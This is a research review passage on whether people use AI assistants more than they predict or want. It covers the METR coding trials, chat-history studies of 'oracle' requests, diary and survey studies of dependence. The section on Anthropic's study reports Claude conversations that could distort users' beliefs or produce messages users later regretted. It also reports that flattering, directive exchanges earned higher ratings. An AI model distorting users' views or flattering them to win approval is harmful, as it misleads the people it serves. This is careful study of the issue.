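Experiments with software developers address some of these weaknesses, because they involve longer tasks that people needed to do. The research organisation METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task.

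The developers predicted that AI would cut task time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). As in the chatbot studies, people were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest but wrong about what AI would contribute, and using it barely changed their minds.

The developers were free not to use AI, so misjudging its effect on their speed could have changed how much they used it. If they had known that it was slowing them down, and had cared only about speed, they would have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues suggest that over-optimism may have led them to overuse it. Several developers also said that they sometimes used AI when it wasn't productive because they were in an experiment. But 69% kept using Cursor, the AI code editor from the trial, after it ended. The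 researchers doubt that misjudging speed could alone explain this. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, though another noticed no difference.

The slowdown result applies to early-2025 tools used on code that the developers knew very well. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and by 4% for the new developers, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

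METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. More developers declined to take part if it meant doing half their work unaided. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another didn't complete any of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

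Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. Across all ten, AI saves her 20% of the time. If she keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers will measure no saving. Because of this bias, METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger than its estimates, and that developers in early 2026 were likely gaining more from AI than a year before.

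The first trial may have had a milder form of the problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed important or daunting, to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Becker and colleagues had raised the possibility that heavy AI users would decline to join, but nobody mentioned such a concern to them during recruitment.

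Reluctance to work without AI is not by itself evidence of unintended dependence. METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between the trials, which probably discouraged some people, but it attributes most of the change to developers expecting more from AI. A developer who correctly expects AI to save 18 hours has a good reason to refuse to work without it. Others may refuse because unaided work now feels unpleasant. One developer compared it to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. METR didn't ask developers in either trial how much they wanted to use AI, so the results don't show which of them were content with their reliance and which would have liked to reduce it.

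Surveys don't require people to stop using AI, but they depend on the kind of beliefs that proved wrong in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median increase was between 1.4 and 2 times. METR points out that developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, and that its own staff, who knew this, gave lower estimates of value than any other group. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month.

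METR is also testing whether records of people's work could replace trials. In an early attempt, METR (2026) had an AI model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times as long as with AI, and cover only tasks on which people had chosen to use AI.

### Predictions and behaviour from the same people

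A few newer studies compare what people say with what the same people do, though none compares the predicted and actual amount of AI use. Lai and colleagues found that people misjudge why they want help with emails, and also tested how well the stated reasons predicted choices between pairs of emails. Weighting each email's features by their stated importance predicted the choice correctly 57.7% of the time. Ignoring people's answers and weighting every feature equally did slightly better, at 58.9%, and weights based on people's choices reached 61.3%. The differences are small, and the choices were hypothetical.

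In *Regulating the AI Tutor*, Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama (2026) observed the real requests of 98 German ninth-graders who were given an AI tutor to practise mathematics before an exam. The students first ticked the kinds of help they wanted from a list of eight, and then had to send at least six messages. Most wanted help with learning, and only 11.8% ticked an option for getting just the final solutions.

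Only that option significantly predicted the matching behaviour. Students who had ticked it asked for finished solutions in 46.4% of their requests, compared with 19.2% for other students. 69.7% had said they wanted the tutor to check their understanding, but at least half of the students who asked for help never requested any check.

These gaps are in the kind of help students sought, not the amount. Ticking an option is also a weak form of intention, because the average student ticked nearly five, which would be hard to fit into a session where the typical student sent seven messages. The results are provisional, because an AI model classified the messages and people haven't finished checking its work. The group that wanted final solutions was also tiny. The percentages fit a total of 76 students, not 98, so the group would have had nine people.

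In a direct test, researchers would ask people how often they expect to use an assistant, ask separately how often they would like to, and then count their requests. Making a forecast might still change what people do, which is the risk that led Yu and colleagues to use separate groups. Researchers could measure that effect by asking a random half of the participants for forecasts and recording everyone's use.

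## Usage records compared with what users believe and want

Chat histories show what people asked an assistant, so researchers can compare them with what those people believe they asked. Cheng and colleagues did this with 52 volunteers, focusing on personal matters and on whether people asked the assistant to settle a question for them or to help them settle it themselves.

### Asking for an answer or for help with thinking

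On the definition used by Cheng and colleagues, people treat an LLM as an *oracle* when they turn to it as an authority on a subjective personal question. The researchers describe four oracle roles and pair each with a role that leaves more of the thinking to the user. The analyst might send requests like these:

| Task | Oracle role | Non-oracle role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | *Interpreter*: "Is my colleague angry with me?" | *Contextualizer*: "What might explain her short reply?" |
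| Judging right and wrong | *Evaluator*: "Was I rude in that meeting?" | *Deliberator*: "How might different people see what I said?" |
| Choosing what to do | *Decision-maker*: "Should I apply for the job?" | *Strategist*: "What are my options?" |
| Writing | *Ghost-writer*: "Write her an apology." | *Editor*: "Make my apology shorter." |

The eight roles exclude factual questions, coding, translation and fiction. They also exclude messages in which people only describe their feelings, because the researchers counted only explicit requests.

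The roles describe how a person asks, regardless of the stakes, so asking for a plan for the evening and asking whether to resign both count as oracle requests. The roles also don't show whether the person follows the answer. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's reactions to a coin flip reflected what they already preferred. Similarly, someone whose chatbot tells her to turn down a job may learn from her disappointment that she wants it.

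With more than 200,000 messages to label, the researchers used an LLM, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gave each message one of the eight roles or marked it as not applicable. Two experts independently labelled 219 of the messages as a check, and the model's labels matched theirs more than 70% of the time. Some matches happen by luck, so researchers usually report a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

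With nine labels, chance agreement is about 11%, so 70% agreement corrected for chance is (0.70 − 0.11) ÷ (1 − 0.11), or about 0.66. The model's kappa was 0.71 with one expert and 0.65 with the other, about the same as the experts' kappa with each other, though many messages could reasonably fit more than one category. One expert also checked 100 messages that the model had marked as not applicable and agreed on 98 of them.

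### How requests changed over time

The researchers first applied these labels to two public collections. In WildChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT from February 2023 to May 2024, the model matched 11,087 requests to one of the eight roles. In ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 1,058 people in 2026, it matched 3,227. When people wanted to understand or judge something, more than 90% of their requests in both collections were oracle requests. When they wanted to choose or write something, the share was between 44% and 56%.

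Over the months WildChat covers, Interpreter and Evaluator requests each made up a growing share of personal requests (a correlation with time of 0.55 for each), while Strategist requests made up a shrinking share (−0.72). These correlations measure how steadily the shares changed, not how much. When Cheng and colleagues counted all messages instead of only personal requests, only the rise in Interpreter requests remained statistically significant.

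WildChat is also poorly suited to studying how individual users change. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95% of users in a larger release of the dataset had only one conversation, so a trend in such data mostly reflects different people asking different questions.

Donated histories cover the same people for longer. The 52 volunteers in the study by Cheng and colleagues shared labels for 140,834 messages they sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Oracle requests rose steadily as a share of their personal requests, with a correlation with time of 0.80. The shares of Interpreter requests (0.92) and Decision-maker requests (0.72) also rose, while the share of Strategist requests (−0.63) fell.

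Oracle requests rose from 7.3% of all messages in the earliest three-month period to 13.0% in the latest. But the earliest period contains only 82 messages from three people, so 7.3% is six requests. In the latest period, all 52 people together sent 23,714 messages, including about 3,080 oracle requests, or roughly 59 per person. The trend in the share of oracle requests across all the periods is not statistically significant (r = 0.42, p = 0.11).

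Between September 2024 and August 2026, the odds that a message about work or learning asked the assistant for a decision grew by 35% a year, but there was no clear change for messages about relationships. Requests for ghost-writing became less common in both areas, and the odds that a message about relationships asked for it fell by 59% a year. The assistants also changed over this period, and Cheng and colleagues say they can't fully separate the effect of new models from changes in how people behaved or who used AI.

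### What people thought they had asked for

Before uploading their histories, the volunteers picked the roles in which they had used AI and ranked them by frequency. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random guesses among eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers, so the volunteers knew only a little about their own use.

Most of the volunteers' errors made them look more independent than they were. Asking AI to decide what to do came fourth in their rankings but was the most common role in their histories. The Deliberator role came second in their rankings and second to last in their histories. When volunteers placed a non-oracle role in their top three, it was among their three least frequent roles 40% of the time, compared with 12% for oracle roles.

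Part of the mismatch may come from the survey's wording, which described the Deliberator role as helping the user "get more information to make a judgment". Someone who looks up a landlord's legal duties before deciding whether to complain could reasonably choose that description, but the model would classify her question as factual and leave it out. The survey also asked about the past six months, whereas the histories went back as far as 2022, and Cheng and colleagues do not report limiting the comparison to that period. A volunteer whose habits had changed could have described them correctly and still been counted as mistaken.

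Rankings also don't show how large an error is. Suppose the analyst asks for a decision 14 times a month and for options 13 times. If she ranks asking for options first, she is wrong about her most frequent role but may have misjudged her use by only a request or two. To calculate her awareness gap, researchers would need her estimate of the number of requests. But near-ties can't easily explain the overall pattern, because they should produce errors in both directions.

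The volunteers may also have known more than they admitted. To discourage them from giving answers that made them look good, the researchers asked only about the benefits of using AI and never suggested any harms. Even so, it is more flattering to say that you use AI to "help me think through possible options" than to "decide what I should do".

### What people wanted after seeing their record

The volunteers then saw charts of their requests, with examples from their own conversations. All but one accepted the analysis as accurate, and 35 expressed surprise. "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" one wrote. The charts compared oracle with non-oracle requests, so the 66% was presumably a share of that volunteer's personal requests. In the latest period, oracle requests made up 13% of everything the volunteers sent.

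They then rated their AI use against their ideal on a scale from 1 (much less than they want) to 7 (much more), with 4 meaning about right. Twenty-five people said their use was about right, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and four said they used it less. The average rating was 4.62. The 23 must therefore have averaged between about 5.6 and 5.9, so most of them reported a moderate excess.

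When the researchers asked participants what one change they would make, 19 said they would rely less on AI as an oracle. Sixteen of them wanted to change how they made decisions, for instance by trusting their instincts, and three wanted to change how they asked the AI questions. Seven people wanted to expand their use, and six wanted to change nothing.

These answers suggest that many of the volunteers had a preference gap, but they don't establish how much of it concerned oracle requests. The question about ideal use covered AI in general, so someone who felt she used a chatbot too much for work emails could have answered 6 while being happy with the advice it gave her about her sister. The charts may also have created some of the dissatisfaction. They labelled the two kinds of request "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud to see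 most of their requests under the first label. Asking people for one change also encourages them to think of one.

Other answers fit the view that people use AI because it serves them well. When asked what they gained from it, 83% chose new perspectives or possibilities, and 77% chose a clearer understanding of their situation. The most common reason for using AI was that it was available when needed (81%), and 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person. Most also did not want an assistant that would leave the thinking to them. When asked how it should respond to personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned towards reaching their own conclusions, and six leaned towards being told what to do.

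Nobody checked whether the 19 later cut back or how hard they found it, so the study can't distinguish unintended dependence from use that people hadn't noticed.

#### Who volunteered

The 52 participants were also an unusual group. Of 932 people who started the screening survey, 139 met the criteria, which included regular use of Claude or ChatGPT for personal matters and more than 50 past conversations. Only 52 of those 139 completed the study. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share of people who would say they used AI too much could plausibly be between about 32% and 58%, given that 23 of the 52 said so.

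It is hard to know whether people who are willing to share their chat histories are more or less likely than others to regret their use. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of users of the companion service Character.AI, the 237 participants who donated their chats were more likely than the others to be single, had used chatbots for longer, and disclosed more about themselves. If the same holds for ChatGPT and Claude, donors may use AI for personal matters more than other users do.

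*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) found a smaller difference. The researchers asked 767 established ChatGPT users for their records from Prolific, and the 425 who provided them used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who didn't. But they had already selected all 767 for an earlier part of the project, so the comparison leaves out people who would refuse to take part at all.

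### Asking an AI and asking a person

People might send oracle requests because they see AI as an authority, or because of how it answers. To test the first idea, Cheng and colleagues had 520 people discuss a personal decision, such as whether to ask for a raise or contact someone they had lost touch with. Everyone talked to one of three LLMs, but only about half were told they were talking to an AI. The researchers told the rest that they were talking to another participant, instructed the model to pose as a person, and delayed its messages to make this believable.

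People who knew they were talking to an AI sent more oracle requests than those who thought they were talking to a person (20.0% of messages against 11.1%), and were more likely to send at least one (65.4% against 51.2%). Most of the difference came from requests for a decision. The difference remained when the researchers excluded 68 people who had found the supposed human unconvincing.

Most of the gap opened after the conversation had started, which suggests a different cause from the one the researchers set out to test. When people wrote their first messages, they knew whom they were supposedly talking to but hadn't yet seen a reply. Oracle requests made up 29.7% of first messages to the AI and 26.4% of those to the supposed human, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.40). If each person sent seven messages in total, oracle requests made up about 18% of the later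 messages to the AI and about 9% of those to the supposed human.

One likely reason is that the models behaved differently. A model posing as a fellow participant may ask questions back or talk about its own experience, while an ordinary assistant offers advice, which invites more requests for it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the partner's style could explain some of the difference. They also found that people who spent three weeks with a chatbot instructed either to flatter or to challenge them made more oracle requests than people who had a balanced one.

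If an assistant's replies prompt further requests, people may use AI more than they planned without strongly wanting to hand over their decisions. The analyst could open a chat intending only to list the pros and cons of job offers and end up asking which one to accept. The researchers did not ask participants what they had planned to request, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

Both groups changed their minds about the decision by nearly the same amount, 1.03 points with the AI and 1.06 with the supposed human, even though one group sent more oracle requests. People who sent at least one oracle request shifted more than those who sent none (1.16 points against 0.89), but they may have been less sure to begin with.

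### Ratings and regret in conversations with Claude

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* covers far more people but has much less information about each. The researchers had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that were not really their own, or with actions that conflicted with their values. They call this risk *disempowerment potential* because a conversation rarely shows what a user's values are or what the user does next.

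Even the most common kind of severe case, in which Claude might seriously distort a user's view of reality, appeared in only 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A study of coding or office work would therefore miss most of these cases.

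#### How users rated the conversations

Users can give Claude's responses a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers compared these ratings in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern changed when users showed signs of harm. Ratings were well below average when users had apparently acted against their values or adopted judgments that weren't their own. But ratings were above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false.

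The low ratings are less informative than they seem, because the researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will tend to rate it badly. The high ratings are more useful because they show that approval at the time is weak evidence that a person would endorse the exchange later. But they don't show that most of these users would regret it, and the researchers allow that some people may want to defer to an AI. In an experiment on retraining models, Cheng and colleagues likewise found that people slightly preferred more directive answers unless asked to imagine wanting to reason for themselves.

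#### Signs of regret

The clearest examples of regret involve messages that Claude drafted or coached users on. Some users sent these messages to partners, former partners or relatives, then came back to complain. According to one summary, they said "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." These users may have wanted help with the wording but not a message that sounded like somebody else. If so, they regretted the kind of help they had accepted, which a limit on the number of requests would not have addressed.

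About 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) showed signs that users had acted against their values. That is roughly 2% of the 13,172 conversations in which users had handed over decisions or actions to a moderate or severe degree. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers could see regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation. The count would miss someone who sent a message drafted by Claude, lost a friend over it and never told Claude.

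Another 3,850 conversations, about 0.26% of the total, showed moderate or severe dependency, meaning that users had difficulty functioning without the AI or felt distress when they couldn't reach it. The researchers' summary of severe cases describes users who compulsively returned despite saying they intended to act independently. These cases come closest to unintended dependence, since the users stated an intention and failed to carry it out. But the researchers examined each conversation separately, so a person who promises herself every night to stop asking Claude about her marriage, and opens a new chat every morning, would look like several unrelated users.

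Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It also rose within the topics where it was already most common, so a shift towards those topics can't explain the whole increase. However, different people may have started rating their conversations, or users may have become more willing to discuss their problems. The data don't track individuals, so they can't show that anyone grew more dependent.

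### Larger samples and national surveys

Karnam and colleagues surveyed 300 people who also donated their full ChatGPT histories, which contained 138,000 conversations. In the survey, 71% said they used ChatGPT for learning and education, 67% for daily life and decision support, and 45% for medical advice. In the histories, the most common topics were health, at 10.1%, and finance, at 9.4%. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the survey figures are shares of people and the history figures are shares of conversations. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash twice a year can truthfully say she uses it for medical advice, even if such questions are a small share of her conversations.

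The histories point to one way use could grow beyond what people planned. ChatGPT often ends a reply by suggesting a next step, such as turning a list into a schedule. The share of conversations in which users accepted at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period. Across all the data, the model made a suggestion in 42.9% of exchanges, and users followed about 40% of those suggestions.

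Some of the increase could come from longer conversations, which give people more chances to accept a suggestion. A suggestion can also be useful. If the analyst asks for help with a budget and accepts an offer to check her sums, she has sent one more request than she planned, but she may be glad she did. To tell useful suggestions from unwanted ones, researchers would have to ask people afterwards whether they would have made the request unprompted and whether they were pleased with the result.

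National surveys could show how common a preference gap is among ordinary users, but they tend to cover other topics. Pew Research Center's *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covered 5,119 US adults in February 2026. Of the 49% who used chatbots, a third did so several times a day or more, and 20% had used them for emotional support or advice. A quarter of users said they enjoyed chatbots not too much or not at all. None of the published questions covers whether people use chatbots more than they want to, so that quarter may include both reluctant heavy users and people who rarely use chatbots and find them dull.

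Pew Research Center asked people who did not use chatbots for one forecast, how likely they were to start within 12 months. Of these people, 20% thought they were at least somewhat likely to start, and 67% thought it was not too likely or not at all likely. Researchers could calculate the gap between forecast and actual use by asking the same people a year later whether they had started. This gap would cover whether people use chatbots at all, not how heavily they rely on them.

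Fewer people may expect to rely heavily on AI, even as adoption grows. Fortune (2026) describes research by the consultancy Prophet in which 30% fewer users than in 2024 believed they would come to rely on generative AI for most of their daily decisions. If those users now take more decisions to AI than they expected, there is a gap between their forecast and their use. But the finding covers only expectations, and some users may have lowered theirs after learning which decisions AI handles badly.

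Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, on a survey from August 2026, describes Americans as fairly open to AI playing a part in decisions, as long as it does not "make the final call". Asking for a decision was the most common personal request in the donated histories, but this does not necessarily contradict the survey, much of which concerned employers, companies and schools that use AI to evaluate people. Someone can object to an algorithm deciding whether she gets a job and still ask a chatbot whether to apply for it, knowing that she can ignore the answer.

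## Diaries and repeated surveys of AI users

A chat history contains only the requests people sent. It can't show how often they wanted help but didn't ask, or how they would have managed alone. Diaries can record such moments, and repeated surveys of the same people can show whether their view of their own use changes.

### Four working days without LLMs

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, asked 11 people in South Korea to stop using LLMs for four consecutive working days. The researchers, from the university KAIST, chose people who used LLMs often and scored as dependent on them in a questionnaire. They excluded one person who didn't follow the rules. Of the other ten, six were students, and the rest were a DJ, a content creator, a junior software developer and a private English tutor. Anyone who struggled to abstain could install a browser extension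 that blocked the services.

Whenever participants felt the urge to use an LLM, they opened an online diary and wrote down the prompt they wanted to send. They rated the task's difficulty and their stress, and explained how they would do the task instead. They also wrote a reflection each evening and gave an interview of about an hour at the end.

Suppose the analyst had taken part. A survey might ask how much she relies on AI for writing, and she would answer with a general impression. Her diary could show that on Tuesday morning she wanted help wording a reminder about a late invoice, rated the task as very easy, and wrote the email herself. She would probably have forgotten something so small by the time of a survey, and it would not appear in a usage log because she never asked the assistant for help.

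The participants wrote 200 diary entries, which is exactly the minimum the researchers required from ten people writing five entries a day for four days. The total therefore does not measure how often they felt the urge to use an LLM. According to the paper's usage figures, the group normally used LLMs at least 155 times a day, or 620 times in four days. Either participants felt the urge much less often than they normally used LLMs, or they left most of their urges out of the diary.

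Oh and colleagues also drew their findings mainly from the interviews and used the diaries as background. They don't report the stress ratings or how many of the unsent prompts were for easy tasks. The study is therefore better evidence of how people looked back on the four days than of individual moments.

#### What participants had handed over

Participants realised that they had been giving LLMs the core tasks of their professions as well as small chores. Without LLMs, they found it tiring to think up search terms for Google. Some asked other people for help, which they had been avoiding. One had worried about being seen as a "finger prince", Korean slang for someone who bothers others with questions he could easily look up. Two of the ten participants found people more helpful than LLMs.

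A graduate student who normally had ChatGPT revise her English emails to her professor decided they didn't have to be perfect. Oh et al. treat this as an example of lower standards, but it could equally mean that she had been asking for help she didn't need, because asking took so little effort.

Participants often underestimated how long tasks would take without an LLM. The English tutor became nervous when she saw how much longer it took her to find materials. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people predicted the time for unaided work fairly well but expected too much from the chatbot. But those tasks took a few minutes at most, and people may find it harder to predict the time for longer jobs they haven't done alone for months. If so, they could underestimate how much time AI saves them on those jobs and overestimate it on short ones. The diary study can't be used to test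 this because nobody timed the tasks.

Some participants postponed work until the four days were over. An undergraduate said she wouldn't have joined if a coding assignment had been due that week. METR's trials had a similar problem because developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. Going without AI for four days chosen in advance is probably easier than losing it suddenly in a busy week.

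Participants also found that they understood their work better without LLMs, because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and felt more strongly that the results were their own. But not all of them wanted to use LLMs less after the break. The graduate student who had stopped worrying about her English concluded that she was a researcher, not a developer, and that learning to code unaided wasn't worth her time. She had thought about her reliance on LLMs for coding and was content with it.

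The junior developer was less content. He described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug" and blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it.

#### Reorganised work or lost control

Oh and colleagues argue that these difficulties arise because people have reorganised their work around instant help, not because of personal shortcomings or lost skill. Participants compared the experience to living without a car, a dishwasher or Microsoft Word. Someone whose dishwasher breaks will be annoyed, even if she never wanted to wash more dishes by hand. Discomfort without LLMs is therefore weak evidence that people had been using them more than they wanted to.

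The researchers also emphasise social pressure. One graduate student's professor told him to use an LLM to get paperwork over with. Another participant had once considered using LLMs cheating but now thought that people who avoided them only hurt themselves. If he had planned to use them sparingly, he changed his plan as the people around him changed.

However, all ten participants said that using LLMs had got in the way of learning or developing skills. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the difficulties had nothing to do with skill. A person can sensibly reorganise her work around a tool and still lose practice at what it does for her. The undergraduate had never done a coding task without ChatGPT, so she had not acquired the skill in the first place, and she doubted that she had the will to learn.

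The English tutor came closest to describing a loss of control. She compared her growing reliance to wanting to sit when standing, to lie down when sitting, and then to sleep. "I could have just sat there," she said, "but it's like the LLM is trying to send me to sleep." Her comparison suggests that each bit of help made the next more tempting.

The interviews may have encouraged such self-criticism, since the researchers asked which tasks people felt guilty about delegating. They also didn't test anyone's skills.

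The participants' accounts resemble those of the young adults in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, who also felt that their abilities were weakening. Yet as far as the researchers could tell, ten of the 11 participants stopped using AI for four days in return for about $48. This fits the milder, reversible dependence that de Souza Santos and colleagues describe among software workers.

Stopping briefly doesn't show that a person can cut down for good, because she can put off her coding for four days but not for a year. To find out whether participants were dependent in the stricter sense, researchers would have to ask them which tasks they wanted to go back to doing themselves, then check a few months later whether they had done so.

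### Dependence scores over 14 months

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* follows 114 US adults through surveys in June 2024, August 2024 and August 2025. Between the first two surveys, 69 of them talked daily with an AI about social and emotional matters for five weeks, as part of an experiment. The other 45 used AI as they normally would.

The surveys included five statements about dependence, with possible total scores from 5 to 20. Participants also rated their positive and negative attitudes towards AI and their motivations for using it (practical benefits, entertainment, company and escape from problems).

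| Average score | June 2024 | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence (5 to 20) | 6.01 | 6.33 | 6.87 |
| Motivation (1 to 4) | 2.13 | 2.36 | 2.17 |
| Positive attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.84 | 3.90 | 3.65 |
| Negative attitudes (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.17 |

The rise in dependence over the whole period was statistically significant, but scores stayed near the bottom of the scale. The average rose from about 6 to just under 7, where the lowest possible score is 5.

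Scores rose for 41% of participants and stayed the same or fell for the rest. For the overall average to rise by 0.86, the scores of that 41% must have risen by at least two points on average. The overall increase therefore came from a minority who felt noticeably more dependent.

The final year is the only period in the table when people felt more dependent on AI while becoming less motivated to use it. Motivation had risen during the summer of 2024, when many of the participants were in the experiment, and by 2025 it was back to roughly where it had started. The experiment had no clear effect on dependence. In 2025, dependence averaged 7.06 among those who had used AI daily for five weeks and 6.58 among the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

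Both kinds of attitude also weakened in the final year, possibly because AI had become ordinary. When the analyst first used an assistant, she may have been excited by its drafts and worried about her job. A year later she may open it with as little feeling as she opens her email. If she then agrees that she relies on it a lot, she could be describing a habit she would like to break or a tool she finds useful enough to keep using.

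The researchers report that scores on the excessive use and over-reliance parts of the dependence scale rose in the final year. They don't list withdrawal or loss of control among the parts that rose, although increases in those would be stronger evidence that people were struggling to use AI less.

The surveys also can't show whether people used AI more in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 the researchers asked how many times a day people used each of five services. In 2025 they asked about 13 services, with answers ranging from never to several times a day. The answers aren't comparable, so a participant whose dependence score rose may have used AI more, or may have used it as much as before but felt differently about it.

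#### Difficulty controlling use

The 2025 survey also included ten statements about problematic use, meaning use that a person finds hard to regulate and that interferes with the rest of life. One statement, about often opening an AI chatbot without intending to, comes close to measuring the gap between intention and behaviour, but the researchers report only the combined score for all ten. That score averaged 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven of the 114 people scored above the midpoint of 3.

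People who said in August 2024 that they used AI at least partly for company scored about half a point higher on problematic use a year later than others did, and so did those who used it to escape their problems. In 2025, problematic use correlated more strongly with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44).

Part of this result comes from the questions themselves, because one of the ten problematic-use statements is about turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety. When the researchers repeated their main analysis without that statement, emotional use of AI still accounted for much of the link between earlier motivation and later problematic use. If they are right, counting requests would be a poor way to find people who are losing control. Someone who sends 40 requests a week about budgets may be less likely to struggle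 than someone who sends ten about her marriage.

Social pressure seems to have mattered less to these participants than to the Korean ones. They gave an average rating of only 1.68 out of 5 to statements about using AI because other people used it, encouraged it or required it. But the researchers had picked the Korean participants, most of them students, for their dependence, while the Americans came from Prolific's general pool of paid participants. Pressure could explain much of the reliance in a university laboratory but very little of it among people who use a chatbot at home.

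### Dropout and repeated questions

Of the 149 people who completed the 2024 experiment, 35 did not answer the follow-up survey. They tended to be younger and more impulsive, and 74% had reported a mental-health condition, compared with 47% of those who answered. The researchers therefore think the remaining sample was at lower risk of problematic use than the original.

Dropout could also have made dependence seem to rise more than it did, because people who had lost interest in AI might have ignored later surveys about it. The people who dropped out had started with dependence scores similar to everyone else's, but nobody knows how their scores changed afterwards.

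Larger studies often lose more people. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes a study that surveyed Americans about their favourite AI assistant six times between late 2024 and mid-2025, roughly every two months. The first survey had 1,007 participants and the last had 434.

Losses on that scale can create an apparent trend when nobody has changed their answer. Suppose that 500 keen users rate their willingness to delegate to AI at 4 out of 5, and 500 wary users rate it at 2. The average is 3. If 300 keen users and 130 wary ones remain by the last survey, the average will be 3.4, although they all gave the same rating as before. If more of the keen users had left instead, the average would have fallen. Comparing only the people who answered both surveys, as the researchers did with the 114 Americans, avoids this error but doesn't show what happened to everyone else.

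Changes over time are also hard to interpret when a sample grows. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed people about AI and problem-solving three times over six months. The first wave had 21 participants and the second had 36, so at least 15 of the 36 were new. If the newcomers had more experience with AI, the averages could change without any of the original 21 changing how they solved problems. With samples this small, two or three unusual people can also shift an average noticeably. The researchers call it a pilot study.

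Answering the same questions repeatedly can also change people's answers. After a survey asks the analyst in June whether she relies on AI too much, she may start to notice how often she opens it. In August she could report more dependence even if her use hadn't changed. Her second answer might be more accurate, and the apparent rise would come from her becoming more aware of how much she uses AI.

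People may also become more open with researchers they have dealt with before. Among the 114 Americans, the share who reported a mental-health condition rose from 47% to 68% between the first and last surveys. Twenty-five people reported one for the first time, and two stopped reporting one. The researchers can't explain the increase. Some people may have become unwell, while others may have received a diagnosis or felt more comfortable disclosing a condition they already had. If greater openness played a part, it could have raised the dependence scores too.

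Researchers could check whether repeated asking explains the rise by giving the final survey to a similar group who had never seen the questions. That explanation would be plausible if the newcomers averaged about 6 on dependence, but unlikely if they also averaged about 6.9. The check would not rule out the effect of outside events. AI models improved over those 14 months, and people who read news stories about AI dependence may have learned to describe their own use in those terms.

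### Becoming more selective

Other research that follows users over time suggests that some become more cautious with experience. In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025), 49.3% of students trusted an AI coding assistant more after first using it in a lecture, and 16.9% trusted it less. After longer use, increases in trust became less common and decreases more common. This would fit with people being impressed at first and then running into the tool's mistakes.

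Trust differs from reliance, though. A student who has learned that an assistant makes mistakes may ask it for less, or ask for just as much and check the answers more carefully. If she checks more, she could even send more requests than before, because she asks the assistant to explain or correct its code.

Charlotte Kobiella and colleagues returned to a group of knowledge workers a year after first studying their use of LLMs. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* summarises their findings, saying that the workers had moved from experimenting with LLMs to using them more selectively, depending on whether it made them more efficient, left them in control and kept their work fulfilling. They seem to have adjusted their use as they learned where AI helped them.

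People can become more selective about using an assistant without using it less. The analyst might stop asking for help with thank-you notes and start using the assistant for every budget. Her requests could rise from 40 to 60 while her preference gap disappeared, because she would now want to make all 60.

### Why repeated surveys don't establish causes

Repeated surveys, unlike a single survey, can show the order in which people's answers change. If the analyst's use of AI rises in March and she reports feeling dependent in May, the feeling in May can't have caused the rise in March. But repeated surveys can't show what changed before the first one. The American study measured problematic use only in 2025, so it can't show whether people who used AI for company or escape in 2024 developed a problem afterwards or already had one.

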